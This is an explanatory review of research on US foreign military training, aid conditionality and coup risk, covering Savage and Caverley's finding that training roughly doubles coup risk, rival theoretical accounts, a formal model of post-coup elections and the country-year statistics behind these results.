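# Foreign Military Training, Aid Conditionality and Coup Risk

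## Coups, foreign military training and conditions on aid

A coup is an illegal seizure of executive power by force or the threat of force, usually by soldiers or other state insiders. Most coups involve few people and little violence, unlike revolutions and civil wars. Four junior officers started the 1994 coup in The Gambia, and three of them had attended officer training in the United States a few years earlier. Coups have historically been the most common irregular way for governments to lose power, though a large share of attempts fail.

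A coup attempt is any coup that plotters actually launch, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers mostly exclude plots that never got under way and plots that a government merely alleges, because a ruler who wants to purge his officers has good reason to invent one. A military-backed coup attempt is one that soldiers lead or materially support. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) counted these using two existing lists of coups. They included every attempt led by an officer, then searched the rest for less visible military help, since soldiers can be vital to a coup that a civilian fronts. Soldiers led or materially supported 89 percent of the coups in their data.

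Coups are rare in any one country and year. Savage and Caverley covered 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found military-backed attempts in 286 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). If all 189 countries had existed throughout, that would be just under 4 percent of 7,560 country-years. The true rate is a little higher because many became independent during the period. Attempts also cluster, because a recent coup is the best predictor of the next one. The yearly risk for an average country is lower, nearer 1 percent.

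### Foreign military training

Foreign military training is instruction that one state gives to members of another state's armed forces. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon office that manages US arms sales and training, defines it broadly. *International Training*, a chapter of DSCA's manual, includes classroom and field instruction, correspondence courses and computer-aided teaching, in the United States or overseas. Other states also train foreign forces. Moussa Dadis Camara, who led a coup in Guinea in 2008, had trained in Germany. But most of the research concerns the United States, which trains more people than other states could easily match and publishes more about its training.

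That research centres on International Military Education and Training (IMET), the US grant programme that pays for foreign officers' courses. It dates from 1976, according to *International Military Education and Training* (2011), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO. Its objectives include making foreign forces more professional and increasing their respect for democratic values and human rights. The State and Defense Departments run it jointly. Most of its students are junior and senior officers, although the law also admits some civilians. Professional military education receives the largest share of the money (Fortune, 2019), and English lessons and technical courses receive much of the rest.

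Courses last from a few weeks in the student's own country to a year in the United States. Amadou Sanogo, the army captain who led Mali's coup of March 2012, studied English in Texas and intelligence in Arizona, worked with the marines in Virginia and took the basic course for infantry officers in Georgia. This was ordinary but thorough training for a junior officer.

IMET graduates are not a random sample of their armies, which affects what researchers can infer from them. In *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), a summary of their work for general readers in War on the Rocks, Savage and Caverley explain that the two US departments set a quota for each country and then largely let the recipient government pick the students. US officials vet the nominees under the Leahy laws, which bar help to units implicated in grave human rights abuses. US guidance asks for students with leadership potential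 who are likely to move into a job that uses the course, so some graduates would have risen without it.

Training also differs by who pays for it, and DSCA uses this to determine which rules apply. A foreign government can buy training through Foreign Military Sales, or the United States can pay through IMET, other State Department grants or programmes on the Pentagon's own budget. A rich state that buys a place at a US war college exchanges one resource for another, whereas a poor state under IMET receives something it could neither provide at home nor afford abroad. Savage and Caverley concentrated on IMET partly for that reason.

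Arms transfers differ from training, though the official categories overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes how Foreign Military Sales covers weapons, services and training, and DSCA tells its planners to consider training whenever they schedule an equipment delivery. The useful distinction is between equipment and what people gain from training. A ruler can keep tanks far from the capital or give them to a unit commanded by his cousin. He has less control over what a captain knows, whom the captain met on the course and how much other soldiers respect him. Researchers call these skills, personal ties and standing human capital.

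The Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program, a newer programme related to IMET, began in 2002 and is now called the Regional Defense Fellowship Program. The Defense Department funds it and largely runs it. It takes relatively senior officers, does not make human rights and civilian control central to its teaching, and admits students from countries too rich for IMET, such as Japan and Australia. In 2013 it trained 3,098 students from 131 countries for $32 million. Researchers can use it as a check on findings about IMET because its places do not depend on a country's poverty, so a pattern that appears in both programmes is harder to attribute to poverty alone.

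### How much training there is

In fiscal 2015, about 76,400 students from 154 countries took part in US foreign military training of all kinds, which cost $876.5 million. Around $300 million of that was aid; the rest included training that foreign governments paid for themselves. These figures are dated, but they show how much larger US training as a whole is than IMET, which received $108 million for more than 120 countries in 2010, by GAO's count.

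IMET's budget has changed little since. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2026) puts it at $119.15 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, after the Trump administration had asked for $95 million. That is about a tenth more than in 2010, much less than prices have risen. Foreign Military Financing, the account that helps other governments buy US weapons and services, received about $6.16 billion in fiscal 2026, some fifty times as much. Any effect IMET has on the politics of participating countries is therefore not due to the amount of money spent.

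Enrolment is harder to follow. US law requires the two departments to report every year on all the military training they provide to foreigners, according to DSCA's *Foreign Military Training and DoD Engagement Activities of Interest* (2025). But Security Force Monitor, which turns the reports into a searchable database of 255,007 training entries, found in December 2024 that the editions covering 2021 to 2023 had not appeared online and that neither department had given a reason (*Data Update*, 2024). Fortune reported more than 5,000 students from 153 countries in late 2019, but this figure is not directly comparable with 76,400 because it counts people enrolled at one moment rather than everyone who passed through in a year.

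Even a complete report would miss some contact between US and foreign soldiers, because DSCA excludes military exercises, institutional advising and Joint Combined Exchange Training, in which US special forces train alongside foreign units. A country with no recorded training may still have had extensive contact with US forces.

### Conditions on aid

Aid conditionality is a donor's practice of giving, cutting or restoring aid according to what the recipient does. There are two kinds of conditions, which people often confuse.

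Democratic conditions concern how a government gains and holds power. Donors usually demand a competitive election, meaning one in which opposition is allowed, more than one party may run and the leader's office is contested. Economic conditions concern how a government manages its budget and markets. In a familiar example from the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lent to poor countries on condition that they cut spending, sell state companies or let their currencies fall.

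Pooling economic conditions with demands for elections would be a mistake when studying coups. An economic condition affects the government in office, and the spending it cuts may include soldiers' pay. A demand for elections after a coup affects the people who have just taken power. Evidence that one kind of condition changes what coup-makers do is therefore weak evidence about the other. Donors can also verify an election more easily than a budget, because it takes place in public on a set date, although a ruler can still rig it.

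A threat to withhold aid puts more pressure on a country with high aid dependence, meaning that it receives a lot of aid as a share of its GDP. A junta whose country gets a tenth of its income from donors has more reason to comply than an oil exporter's junta. Donors can also withhold training, and US law requires a cut-off of IMET when soldiers overthrow an elected government. IMET is therefore a possible cause of coups, and its loss is one of the penalties for them.

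### Reading the country statistics

Much of the evidence comes from tables in which each row is a country-year. The row for The Gambia in 1994 has a 1 in the column for coup attempts; a year without an attempt has a 0. Other columns hold variables such as the number of IMET students, income per head and the years since the last coup. Researchers usually take these from the year before, so that a coup cannot have caused the training recorded in its row.

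Comparing how often coups follow training with how often they occur without it can be misleading, because countries that receive training differ from those that do not. Poor states receive more aid and also have more coups, so a raw comparison might attribute the effects of poverty to training. The United States also tends to reduce training after a coup, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction because some of the countries at highest risk then receive less training.

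Logistic regression is the standard way to compare more nearly like with like when the outcome is a yes or a no. Write p for the probability of a coup attempt in a country-year. The odds are p / (1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The model assumes that

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where ln is the natural logarithm, x₁ might be the amount of training, x₂ income per head, and so on through the other columns. A computer then searches for the values of b that make the observed pattern of ones and zeros most probable. If b₁ is positive, more training goes with a higher risk among countries that are alike on the other columns. A result is statistically significant when a relationship that strong would seldom turn up by luck alone.

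The model uses the logarithm of the odds because a straight line drawn through p itself would eventually predict a probability below zero, which is a problem with events this rare. Each unit of x₁ multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the change in probability depends on a country's starting risk. Doubling the odds raises a 1 percent risk to about 2 percent, but a 20 percent risk to about 33 percent. Researchers often convert their coefficients into predicted probabilities for an average country, which is what most readers want.

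Holding the other variables constant controls for less than it seems to, because the model can adjust only for what someone has measured. If ambitious officer corps both seek out foreign courses and plot more coups, and the data don't record ambition, the training coefficient will include some of the effect of ambition.

Savage, in *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, estimates that in the average case the risk of a coup attempt in a given year rises from 1 percent to 2 percent with foreign military training. That doubles the relative risk and adds one percentage point to the absolute risk. If those yearly risks held steady for ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. A ruler who wants better infantry officers might accept that increase. A donor with programmes in a hundred such countries should expect roughly one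 additional attempt a year, assuming that the training is the cause.

### The two findings, and why they bear on AI forces

Savage and Caverley found that receiving any IMET training is associated with roughly double the risk of a military-backed coup attempt in a country. Research on aid conditions has found that, since the end of the Cold War, coup-makers have become more likely to hold elections soon after taking power, and that donors' willingness to tie aid to democracy helps explain this change.

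The training result is the more disputed of the two findings. The encyclopedia entry *Foreign Military Training and Coups d’État* calls the results mixed, with some studies finding the opposite relationship, and attributes this partly to research that lumps together different donors and political settings. It also points out that states train foreign militaries for their own security, and rarely to change how those militaries treat their governments, so any effects on coups are side effects.

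Both findings now bear on AI forces, meaning armed forces in which AI systems do much of the work that soldiers and staff officers used to do. A state that buys such a force from abroad relies on its supplier (the foreign company or state that trains, sells, hosts or updates the systems) for the force's competence, much as a small army relies on foreign schools to train its best officers. It may also rely on the supplier for continued service, much as a poor government relies on donors for next year's money.

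These two kinds of reliance are fairly separate for human officers. Under DSCA's rules, a government that receives US training may not pass it on or use it for another purpose without US consent, but the United States cannot take back what an officer has learned. A supplier that hosts an AI system, or whose updates the system needs, may be able to withdraw the competence itself, even during a coup. Savage and Caverley's data end in 2009 and include no forces that rely on such systems, so applying their result to AI means arguing from the mechanism behind it.

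## Theories of how training and aid conditions change a plotter's choice

A soldier considering a coup needs a reason to want the government gone and a fair chance of removing it. Foreign training could change either, and researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Some expect trained officers to become more reluctant to seize power, while others expect them to get better at it or to come home with a lower opinion of the people they serve. Aid conditions affect how much a plotter can expect to keep after a successful coup.

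### The norms account

Norms are shared standards of proper behaviour. The norm of civilian control of the military requires soldiers to carry out a civilian government's lawful orders even when they think the orders foolish. Ruby and Gibler (2010) argue that foreign officers learn this norm in American classrooms and by living in the United States, and that their countries have fewer coups as a result.

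The strongest version of the argument is that training abroad can discourage coups through what officers see and whom they meet, even if lectures don't change their minds. An officer who spends a year at a US war college can watch generals lose a budget argument to elected politicians and go back to work. He also makes friends among officers from other countries, who might think less of him if he staged a coup. In *Professionalism*, a blog post about the Egyptian army, Farley describes military officers as an international community whose norms increasingly include a reluctance to take part directly in politics. If many graduates go on to senior posts, a small programme could eventually influence a whole army.

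Atkinson (2006), in *Constructivist Implications of Material Power*, argues more broadly that contact between armed forces can change political ideas in the states they serve. She also found that US training made an army more likely to refuse to put down a popular movement for liberal reform. Supporters of democracy would welcome that refusal, but a dictator might see it as little different from a coup.

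US officials have relied on the norms account to justify training. Savage and Caverley cite 1999 testimony to Congress that a learned respect for civilian control had prevented coups that falling defence budgets would otherwise have provoked. Such claims are hard to check because prevented coups leave no record, while coups by graduates are much easier to find. Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* lists Mali, Egypt and Guinea. In Guinea, the soldiers who took power were in the middle of training with US Army special forces.

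A list of coup leaders trained by the United States doesn't refute the norms account. The United States has trained officers from most countries in the world, so some coup leaders would be graduates even if training made each graduate less likely to plot. To test the account, researchers need to estimate whether countries with more training have more coups than they would have had without it.

A better objection is that courses are short. Savage and Caverley point out that a few weeks or months of instruction would have to outweigh everything an officer learned before it, as well as the pay, promotions and threats he faces afterwards. They mention Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan and Abdel-Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt, who both enjoyed their time in the United States and later overthrew elected governments. The norms can also conflict. An officer whose president tells him to fire on peaceful protesters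 can't both obey and respect human rights. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021) examines this dilemma.

### The human capital account

Savage and Caverley begin by arguing that coup plotters rarely use aircraft or armour in large numbers, because they mainly need to seize a few prominent places quickly, such as the palace and the radio station. Getting the rest of the army to go along is harder. Most soldiers want to avoid shooting at each other and to end up on the winning side, so each waits to see what the others will do. A small group that makes its victory look inevitable can therefore often win with little fighting. This idea, as presented in War on the Rocks, comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that coups depend less on firepower than on the ability to shape what everyone else expects to happen.

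If that's right, ordinary military instruction helps a plotter even when nobody intends it to. Secure communication, discipline with weapons and the ability to act without detailed orders all help a small unit seize a building. Many coups are improvised and clumsy, so in an army with low standards a modest improvement may make a large difference, though it may also not be enough. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian lieutenant colonel with a master's degree from the US National Defense University, wrote a six-page plan for a coup in 2014 that used Pentagon planning terms such as "centers of gravity", but the attempt failed.

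The prestige of foreign training may help a plotter more than the skills it teaches. After his 2012 coup in Mali, Amadou Sanogo wore a US Marine Corps pin from his training. Bruce Whitehouse, who studied the coup, argues that the pin set him apart from other officers as a man with access to outside sources of power. Sanogo had also taught English on his base, so the ordinary soldiers knew and liked him, and he was able to take charge when they mutinied. In Burkina Faso in 2014, two officers competed for power after the president fell. The army and other elites backed Isaac Zida, who was less senior but had trained in the United States.

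Plotters also need accomplices who won't inform on them, and a foreign training course is a good place to meet such people. Moussa Dadis Camara and his fellow plotters in Guinea had trained in Germany and could talk discreetly in German, so people called their takeover "the German coup".

Finally, training can protect officers from punishment. A ruler with few skilled officers can't quickly replace the ones he imprisons, and a foreign power that has invested in an army may hesitate to stop supporting it. In Thailand, a group known as the Young Turks, whose leaders had trained in the United States, attempted a coup in 1981 and failed. All 52 members were back in the army after five weeks in custody and a ceremony of apology.

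Savage and Caverley chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases can show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates. Some of these officers might have become influential without going abroad. Zida may have won support for reasons unrelated to his training.

### Why a ruler can't redirect it

A ruler who fears his army can try coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder to carry out. He might appoint relatives or members of his own ethnic group to key commands, build a second armed force to balance the regular one, or set several security agencies to watch each other. He can also pay his officers well. All of these cost money, so the form of the aid he receives matters.

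Aid is fungible when it frees the recipient's own money for other uses. Suppose a donor pays for $10 million of fuel that the army was going to buy anyway. The treasury now has $10 million to spare, and the president can spend it on his palace guard. Donated weapons can free money in the same way if the government would otherwise have bought similar ones. So aid meant for the army may make the president safer from a coup.

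A place on a US officers' course frees up very little of a poor government's own money, because the government would never have bought the place itself. Before Mali's coup, training made up less than half a percent of US aid to the country. The president also cannot reassign the benefit of training, as he could a tank. Savage and Caverley conclude that training, unlike money and hardware, shifts the balance of power towards the army. Training may even cost a ruler money if he has to pay for more coup-proofing to offset it.

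Training might still free up money, because better soldiers could allow a government to spend less on equipment. Savage and Caverley reply that newly trained officers would resist any cut to their budget. This is plausible, but it assumes that the officers have the influence to do so.

The other difficulty is that rulers largely choose who goes for training. A careful president could send only relatives and officers of his own guard, which would make training a form of coup-proofing. Savage and Caverley's account then depends on skill outlasting loyalty. Sanneh, for example, came home from Washington to command the personal security force of Yahya Jammeh, The Gambia's dictator, who later purged him from the army. Sanneh still had his knowledge when he left for the United States.

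### The professional identity account

Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who most influenced how US officers think about civilian authority, recommended "objective civilian control," in which the government lets officers run their own profession and they stay out of politics in return. This arrangement gives the officer corps a strong identity separate from whichever government is in office.

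That separation protects the government in an established democracy. Huntington recognised that it may not do so elsewhere, because the more professional an army considers itself, the more tempted it is to intervene. This is his critics' main objection to exporting the US model. An officer who believes that he serves the nation, and that the president is robbing it, may come to see a coup as part of his duty.

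Savage and Caverley think professional identity is the norm US courses are most likely to pass on, since officers everywhere are already inclined to accept it. A former professor at the National Defense University, writing about a student of his who had attempted a coup, said the university teaches officers a professional ethic and a picture of how a successful society works, but they then go home to a country where little of it applies.

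Savage and Caverley combine this argument with their own, but the two are separable. On the human capital account, training makes an officer more dangerous by making him more capable, even if his opinions haven't changed. An officer who has learned no useful skills can still become more dangerous on the professional identity account, because he now despises his government. This second possibility should be more awkward for people who hold the norms account, because they also believe that courses change what officers value.

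### What each account predicts

The accounts have different implications for coups that soldiers back, for coups that civilians attempt without them, and for aid that doesn't involve training.

| Account | Military-backed coup attempts | Coup attempts without soldiers | Money and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Fewer, especially in democracies | Possibly more | Little effect, since neither teaches civilian control |
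| Human capital | More, including in democracies | No change | No increase, and perhaps a decrease if rulers spend the savings on coup-proofing |
| Professional identity | More under corrupt or repressive governments, few in settled democracies | No clear prediction | Little effect |

Savage and Caverley reason that if the norms taught in training make soldiers unwilling to use violence for an autocrat, civilians who want to overthrow him run less risk and should try more often. The human capital account gives no reason to expect this, because training soldiers doesn't make civilians more capable.

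Comparing countries can therefore test the norms account fairly directly, and Savage and Caverley's finding that coup risk roughly doubles with training counts against it. Separating human capital from professional identity is harder, since both imply more military-backed attempts. Comparing kinds of government should help, as the table suggests, and so should comparing kinds of course. Instruction in radio procedure mostly gives an officer skills, whereas a seminar on the military profession mostly conveys an ideology. Scharpf and Savage (2025) say in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* that most studies haven't made this distinction. They also criticise the field for concentrating on coups and neglecting the quieter ways in which soldiers influence politics.

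All three mechanisms could operate at once. A course might make one officer more obedient and another more capable. The average effect on a country could then be close to zero even though both officers had changed a good deal, so a study that found no relationship between training and coups wouldn't show that training has no political effects.

### Why rulers accept training that endangers them

If training makes coups more likely, it seems odd that nearly every government eligible for IMET takes part. Some rulers have seen the danger. Saddam Hussein, for example, accepted large quantities of advanced weapons during his war with Iran but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them, because he feared what they might do when they came back.

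Most rulers, however, face more than one threat. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, describes how measures against a coup can leave a leader exposed to rebels, and vice versa. If training adds the one percentage point of yearly coup risk that Savage estimates but cuts the risk of losing to an insurgency by a hypothetical two points, the president should accept it.

Scharpf (2020), in *Why Governments Have Their Troops Trained Abroad*, divides the decision into two steps. A government first sends a few soldiers to show that it means to cooperate with the host country. After making that commitment, it sends more when it faces threats that call for skills it can't teach at home. His evidence is from Latin America. On this view, a government may see the first students partly as a diplomatic gesture, much like a state visit.

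Savage and Caverley add that rulers may be poorly informed. A president might know that training makes a coup easier but not by how much, because his officers have good reason to hide this. He then pays them a little more to be safe and accepts the remaining risk. He might also overestimate a foreign threat, because he relies on his generals to assess it, and give them more capability than he needs to.

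If the rulers with the most to fear from a coup tend to refuse training, as Saddam Hussein did, the countries that accept it are safer than average to begin with. Simply comparing coup rates in countries with and without training will then understate the effect of training on coups. If rulers under threat tend to accept more training, the comparison will overstate the effect.

### A coup as two decisions

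Theories of training mostly stop when soldiers take power, but theories of aid conditions also have to cover what happens afterward, because donors usually can't do much before then. In the working paper *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) treat a coup as two decisions by one person, who first decides whether to attempt it and then, if he wins, whether to hold elections.

Their model places every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. If the plotter does nothing, he gets s, the value to him of life under the present government. If he attempts a coup, it succeeds with probability a, and failure is worth 0. After a success he has two options:

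- He can try to keep power without elections. This works with probability b and is worth 1 if it does. If it doesn't, someone else takes over and he gets 0, so the option is worth b on average.
- He can call elections, which are worth m. Goemans and Marinov set m at the value to him of the policy that the median voter would choose, meaning the voter who stands in the middle of public opinion.

A sensible plotter picks whichever is worth more, so the prize for a successful coup is

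V = the larger of b and m

and he attempts the coup if

aV > s.

A coup that leads to elections makes sense only if m is larger than b and am is larger than s. The second condition means that the plotter must value the result of a vote at more than s / a, which is higher than s because a is less than 1. If his chance of success is one in two, he must value it at more than twice the status quo. Just after a fair election, policy is already close to what the median voter wants, so no coup-maker could gain that much from holding another one. Anyone who attempts a coup then must be planning to stay in power. Goemans and Marinov give Franco's rising in 1936 and Pinochet's coup against Salvador Allende as examples. The Greek colonels also fit, although they seized power in 1967 just before an election that they expected the left to win.

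Goemans and Marinov call the opposite case a guardian coup. Its target is a government that has moved so far from what most people want, through corruption or repression, that soldiers gain from removing it even if they hand over power soon afterwards. Such officers typically promise to clean up the system and then hold a vote, and crowds may welcome them. Goemans and Marinov cite Turkey in 1960, Portugal in 1974 and Bangladesh in 2007.

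A guardian coup is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. The Portuguese officers set out to end their country's colonial wars, and democracy was not among their original aims. In Turkey, General Cemal Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian rule, while some of his younger colleagues wanted to stay in power and reform the country first. Muhammad Naguib and Gamal Abdel Nasser split in a similar way after Egypt's 1952 coup, and Nasser won and kept the officers in power. The model treats divided groups like these as one person with one set of preferences. Goemans and Marinov acknowledge this simplification and let a and b stand for the chances of whichever faction prevails.

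### What donors can change

State weakness raises both probabilities, a and b, because a weak state is easy to seize and its citizens have little power to demand an election. Coups should therefore be most common where elections are least likely to follow, which may be why researchers paid so little attention to elections after coups. Experience with coups mainly raises a, because practiced plotters may avoid mistakes like the one made in Spain in 1981, when officers attempting a coup forgot to cut the king's telephone line and he used it to rally loyal commanders.

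Goemans and Marinov argue that Western donors mainly affect b. A coup is often over within hours, before a foreign government can do much about it, and Western states have been reluctant to join the fighting even where they have troops in the country. For months afterwards, the new rulers need money to pay soldiers and civil servants, and donors have time to insist on elections. The more a country depends on aid, the more this pressure should reduce b.

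This should hold only after the Cold War. Before that, Western governments cared more about which side a junta was on than about whether it held elections. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. Because donors responded inconsistently, aid dependence should have had no consistent effect on whether a coup-maker held elections.

Donors may also influence a. If soldiers who are waiting to see who wins expect a junta to lose its aid and their own pay to suffer, they have a reason to side with the president. Conditions would then deter coups more strongly than Goemans and Marinov allow. This effect depends on junior soldiers thinking about foreign aid during the confusion of a coup, which some might do but many probably wouldn't.

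### A worked example

The examples below use invented numbers and do not come from Goemans and Marinov's paper. In each case, the status quo is worth s = 0.3 to the plotter.

| Situation | a | b | m | V | aV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No donor pressure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Coup, no election |
| Donor pressure | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No coup |
| Donor pressure and foreign training | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Coup, then an election |

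Without donor pressure, the plotter expects to keep power if he wins, which is worth 0.8 to him. He has an even chance of winning, so the attempt is worth 0.40, more than the 0.3 he has now. Donors then make it much harder to rule without a vote, and b, the value of keeping power, falls to 0.4. He would now prefer to call elections after winning, which is worth 0.5. That makes the attempt worth 0.25, less than the 0.3 he already has, so he does not attempt a coup.

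The donors in this example deter a coup by making success less valuable, without changing the plotter's chance of success. He now needs a chance of at least 0.6 (0.3 / 0.5) before he will try, up from 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). If foreign training then raises his chance to 0.7, the coup goes ahead, although it now ends in elections.

Training a country's officers and making aid conditional on elections can work against each other, even when the same government does both. Goemans and Marinov say they know of no factor that makes coups easier to carry out but makes it harder to rule afterwards without elections. A donor that combines these two policies might have both effects.

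Pressure also has a limit in this example. Once b has fallen below m, reducing it further makes no difference, because the plotter has already switched to elections and the prize stays at m. Even if donors made it impossible to rule without a vote, the trained plotter in the last row would still go ahead with the coup.

Goemans and Marinov don't discuss training, but the rival accounts of it fit easily into their model. The human capital that officers gain from training raises a. If they also absorb respect for civilian control, they lose something by breaking the rule, which has the same effect as raising s. In the last row, training would have to increase s from 0.3 to at least 0.35 to cancel the gain in competence. Both effects could be real, so Ruby and Gibler's disagreement with Savage and Caverley is more usefully treated as a question of which effect is larger.

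Professional contempt for the government lowers s. If it lowered s to 0.2 in the second row, the officer would attempt the coup even without new skills.

Protection from punishment raises the value of failure, which the model fixes at 0. If a failed plotter can expect a few weeks in custody and his old job back, as in Thailand, failure might be worth 0.12 to him. The attempt in the second row is then worth 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.31, which is just enough to make him attempt the coup.

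### If the coup-maker can win the vote

The least secure part of the model is the value of m, because Goemans and Marinov assume that a coup-maker gets only the median voter's policy from an election. This is reasonable if he holds the election and returns to his unit, but much less so if he runs for president himself, keeps his strongest rivals off the ballot and has the state broadcaster on his side. In that case he gets the policy he wants and stays in office, and his foreign aid may also resume.

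If control of the campaign raises m from 0.5 to 0.7, the attempt in the second row of the example, with donor pressure and no foreign training, is now worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the coup goes ahead. If m reaches 0.8, donor pressure doesn't reduce the prize at all. The policy would then look successful to donors because juntas would keep holding elections on schedule, even though coups would be as attractive as before.

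Goemans and Marinov have some evidence that elections usually meant giving up office for coup leaders, although some won. The coup leader was out of power after 78 percent of 55 post-coup elections during the Cold War and after 76 percent of 29 held since. Observers judged most of the post-Cold War elections they monitored to be free of fraud.

These figures support the assumption less than they first appear to, because a plotter is deterred by the result he expects when he decides to act, and an officer who lost may well have thought he would win. An officer can also leave office without losing much if a friend succeeds him or the army keeps control of its own budget. According to Good Authority's *A coup for democracy*, General Salou Djibo of Niger, who took power in 2010, held elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. A guarantee of staying out of prison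 is worth much more than a say in policy.

Donors who support immunity for coup-makers may secure an election but encourage the next coup. A coup-maker who expects an elected government to prosecute him might value a vote at only 0.3 and trying to keep power at 0.4, so he would try to keep power. An amnesty that raises that value, m, to 0.65 would lead him to hold the vote. But if the next plotter expects the same terms and has an even chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is 0.325, more than the 0.3 he gets by staying loyal. A rule barring coup-makers from standing for election would reduce m directly, which a demand for elections alone can't do, but it would also give a junta already in power another reason to delay the vote.

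## Country statistics on foreign training and coups

Savage and Caverley used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 to test the rival predictions about training. Most later researchers on the question dispute their result, so this section describes their method in some detail.

### How Savage and Caverley measured training

They counted IMET students in three ways. The simplest measure is whether a country sent anyone in a given year. The other two are the logarithms of the number of students in that year and over the previous five years, so a rise from 10 students to 100 counts for as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. The five-year total follows Ruby and Gibler's earlier study, and it probably fits the theory better, because officers remember a course for more than a year. Three of the four Gambian plotters of 1994 had trained in 1990 and 1991, so a count of the previous year's students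 would have missed them.

Counting students also gives a three-week course in their own country the same weight as a year at a US war college. Savage and Caverley therefore repeated the analysis using dollars spent instead of the number of students, and then again after adding the Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program.

The estimates adjust for many other differences between countries, including income, economic growth, oil revenue, democracy, the age of the regime, civil war, terrorist attacks, the size of the army, military spending per soldier, the division of the ground forces into rival units, how closely a government's UN votes match those of the United States, and the time since the last coup.

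Governments in trouble often publish poor statistics, so dropping every row with a gap would probably have excluded many of the countries Savage and Caverley most wanted to study. They used multiple imputation instead, in which a computer fills each gap with several plausible values to produce several complete versions of the data. They then ran the model on each version and combined the results, so that uncertainty about the missing values widened the final margin of error.

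Savage and Caverley also tried matching, which pairs each country-year that had training with the most similar one that had none and compares the two groups. Matching depends less on choosing the right equation, but as they say, it doesn't solve the problem of missing variables.

### The raw rates

Caverley gave the underlying counts in an interview in The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem*. The counts cover IMET and the fellowship programme together.

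| Training in the previous year | Country-years | Military-backed coup attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 3,274 | 165 | 5.0% |
| None | 4,101 | 110 | 2.7% |

The article gives 5.3 percent for countries with training. Dividing 165 by the 3,109 trained country-years without an attempt gives the same number, so the published figure may be the odds rather than the rate. The difference is too small to matter here. The table also has 275 attempts, compared with 286 in the article. Some of the missing attempts may fall in 1970, which has no earlier year of training data.

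On these counts, the relative risk is 5.0 / 2.7, or about 1.9. The absolute difference is 2.4 percentage points, or one additional attempt for every 42 country-years of training. The usual 95 percent range for the relative risk is about 1.5 to 2.4, but this assumes that country-years are independent. Coups cluster in the same countries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Savage and Caverley also report that 60 percent of military-backed coup attempts, 165 of 275, happened in countries that had received training the year before. This figure means very little without the share of all country-years that involved training. That share was 44 percent, so chance alone would have put about 122 of the attempts in trained country-years. If the share had been 60 percent, 165 attempts is what chance would have produced. If it had been 80 percent, training would have appeared to protect against coups,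 because the attempt rate would have been 2.8 percent in the 5,900 trained country-years and 7.5 percent in the 1,475 untrained ones.

The table describes countries, so it doesn't show whether the plotters themselves were trained. The Nation reports that American trainees overthrew their governments in 72 of the 165 attempts, but 72 is the number of successful coups in countries that had received training. Some of their leaders may never have taken a US course. The human capital account could still apply to those coups, because graduates teach their colleagues, but the counts can't show that this happened.

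Coup attempts may also have succeeded more often in countries with trained militaries. Of the 165 attempts there, 72 succeeded, or 44 percent. Savage and Caverley write in War on the Rocks that trained militaries accounted for almost two-thirds of all successes, which implies that roughly a third of attempts in untrained countries succeeded.

### What the adjusted estimates add

The raw doubling could appear even if training had no effect. Suppose that poor countries have a yearly coup risk of 6 percent and rich ones 1 percent, regardless of who trains their officers. If poor countries account for 80 percent of the trained country-years but only 34 percent of the untrained ones, the coup rates would be 5.0 and 2.7 percent, as in the table. These shares are invented, but trained country-years do come disproportionately from poor countries, because IMET excludes rich ones, which rarely have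 coups.

Savage and Caverley's adjusted estimates are therefore more informative, and they are about as large as the raw difference. Every measure of training had a statistically significant positive relationship with military-backed attempts. Country-years at the 75th percentile of training had roughly twice the predicted probability of an attempt as those at the 25th, and the same was true of spending.

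This is weaker evidence of a dose effect than it seems. More than half of the country-years in the table had no training, so if Savage and Caverley calculated the percentiles over all of them, the 25th percentile is zero students. The comparison is then between no training and a fair amount of it, much like the yes-or-no measure, and doesn't establish that a country with 200 students has a higher coup risk than one with 50.

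Savage's predicted probabilities for the average case, which rise from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, are also less than half the raw rates in the table. A few countries with many coups pull up the raw rates, while the predictions are for an average country.

Training raised the predicted probability of a successful coup by about 0.8 percentage points, or around 150 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 0.5 percent to 1.3 percent a year. The proportional increase is larger than for coup attempts and the absolute increase is smaller, because successful coups are rarer.

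### Democracies, other aid and coups without soldiers

Savage and Caverley analysed democracies separately and still found that more training was associated with more coup attempts. This result is the most serious problem for the norms account. An officer who returns to an elected government faces no conflict between obeying it and respecting citizens' rights, so lessons in civilian control should work there if they work anywhere. The estimate was smaller for democracies than for other governments, but Savage and Caverley warn against reading much into the difference.

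Savage and Caverley also compared training with other kinds of aid. US military aid was slightly negatively related to coups, but not to a statistically significant degree, and foreign aid in general had little effect. They take this as support for their view that training, unlike money and weapons, is mostly not fungible.

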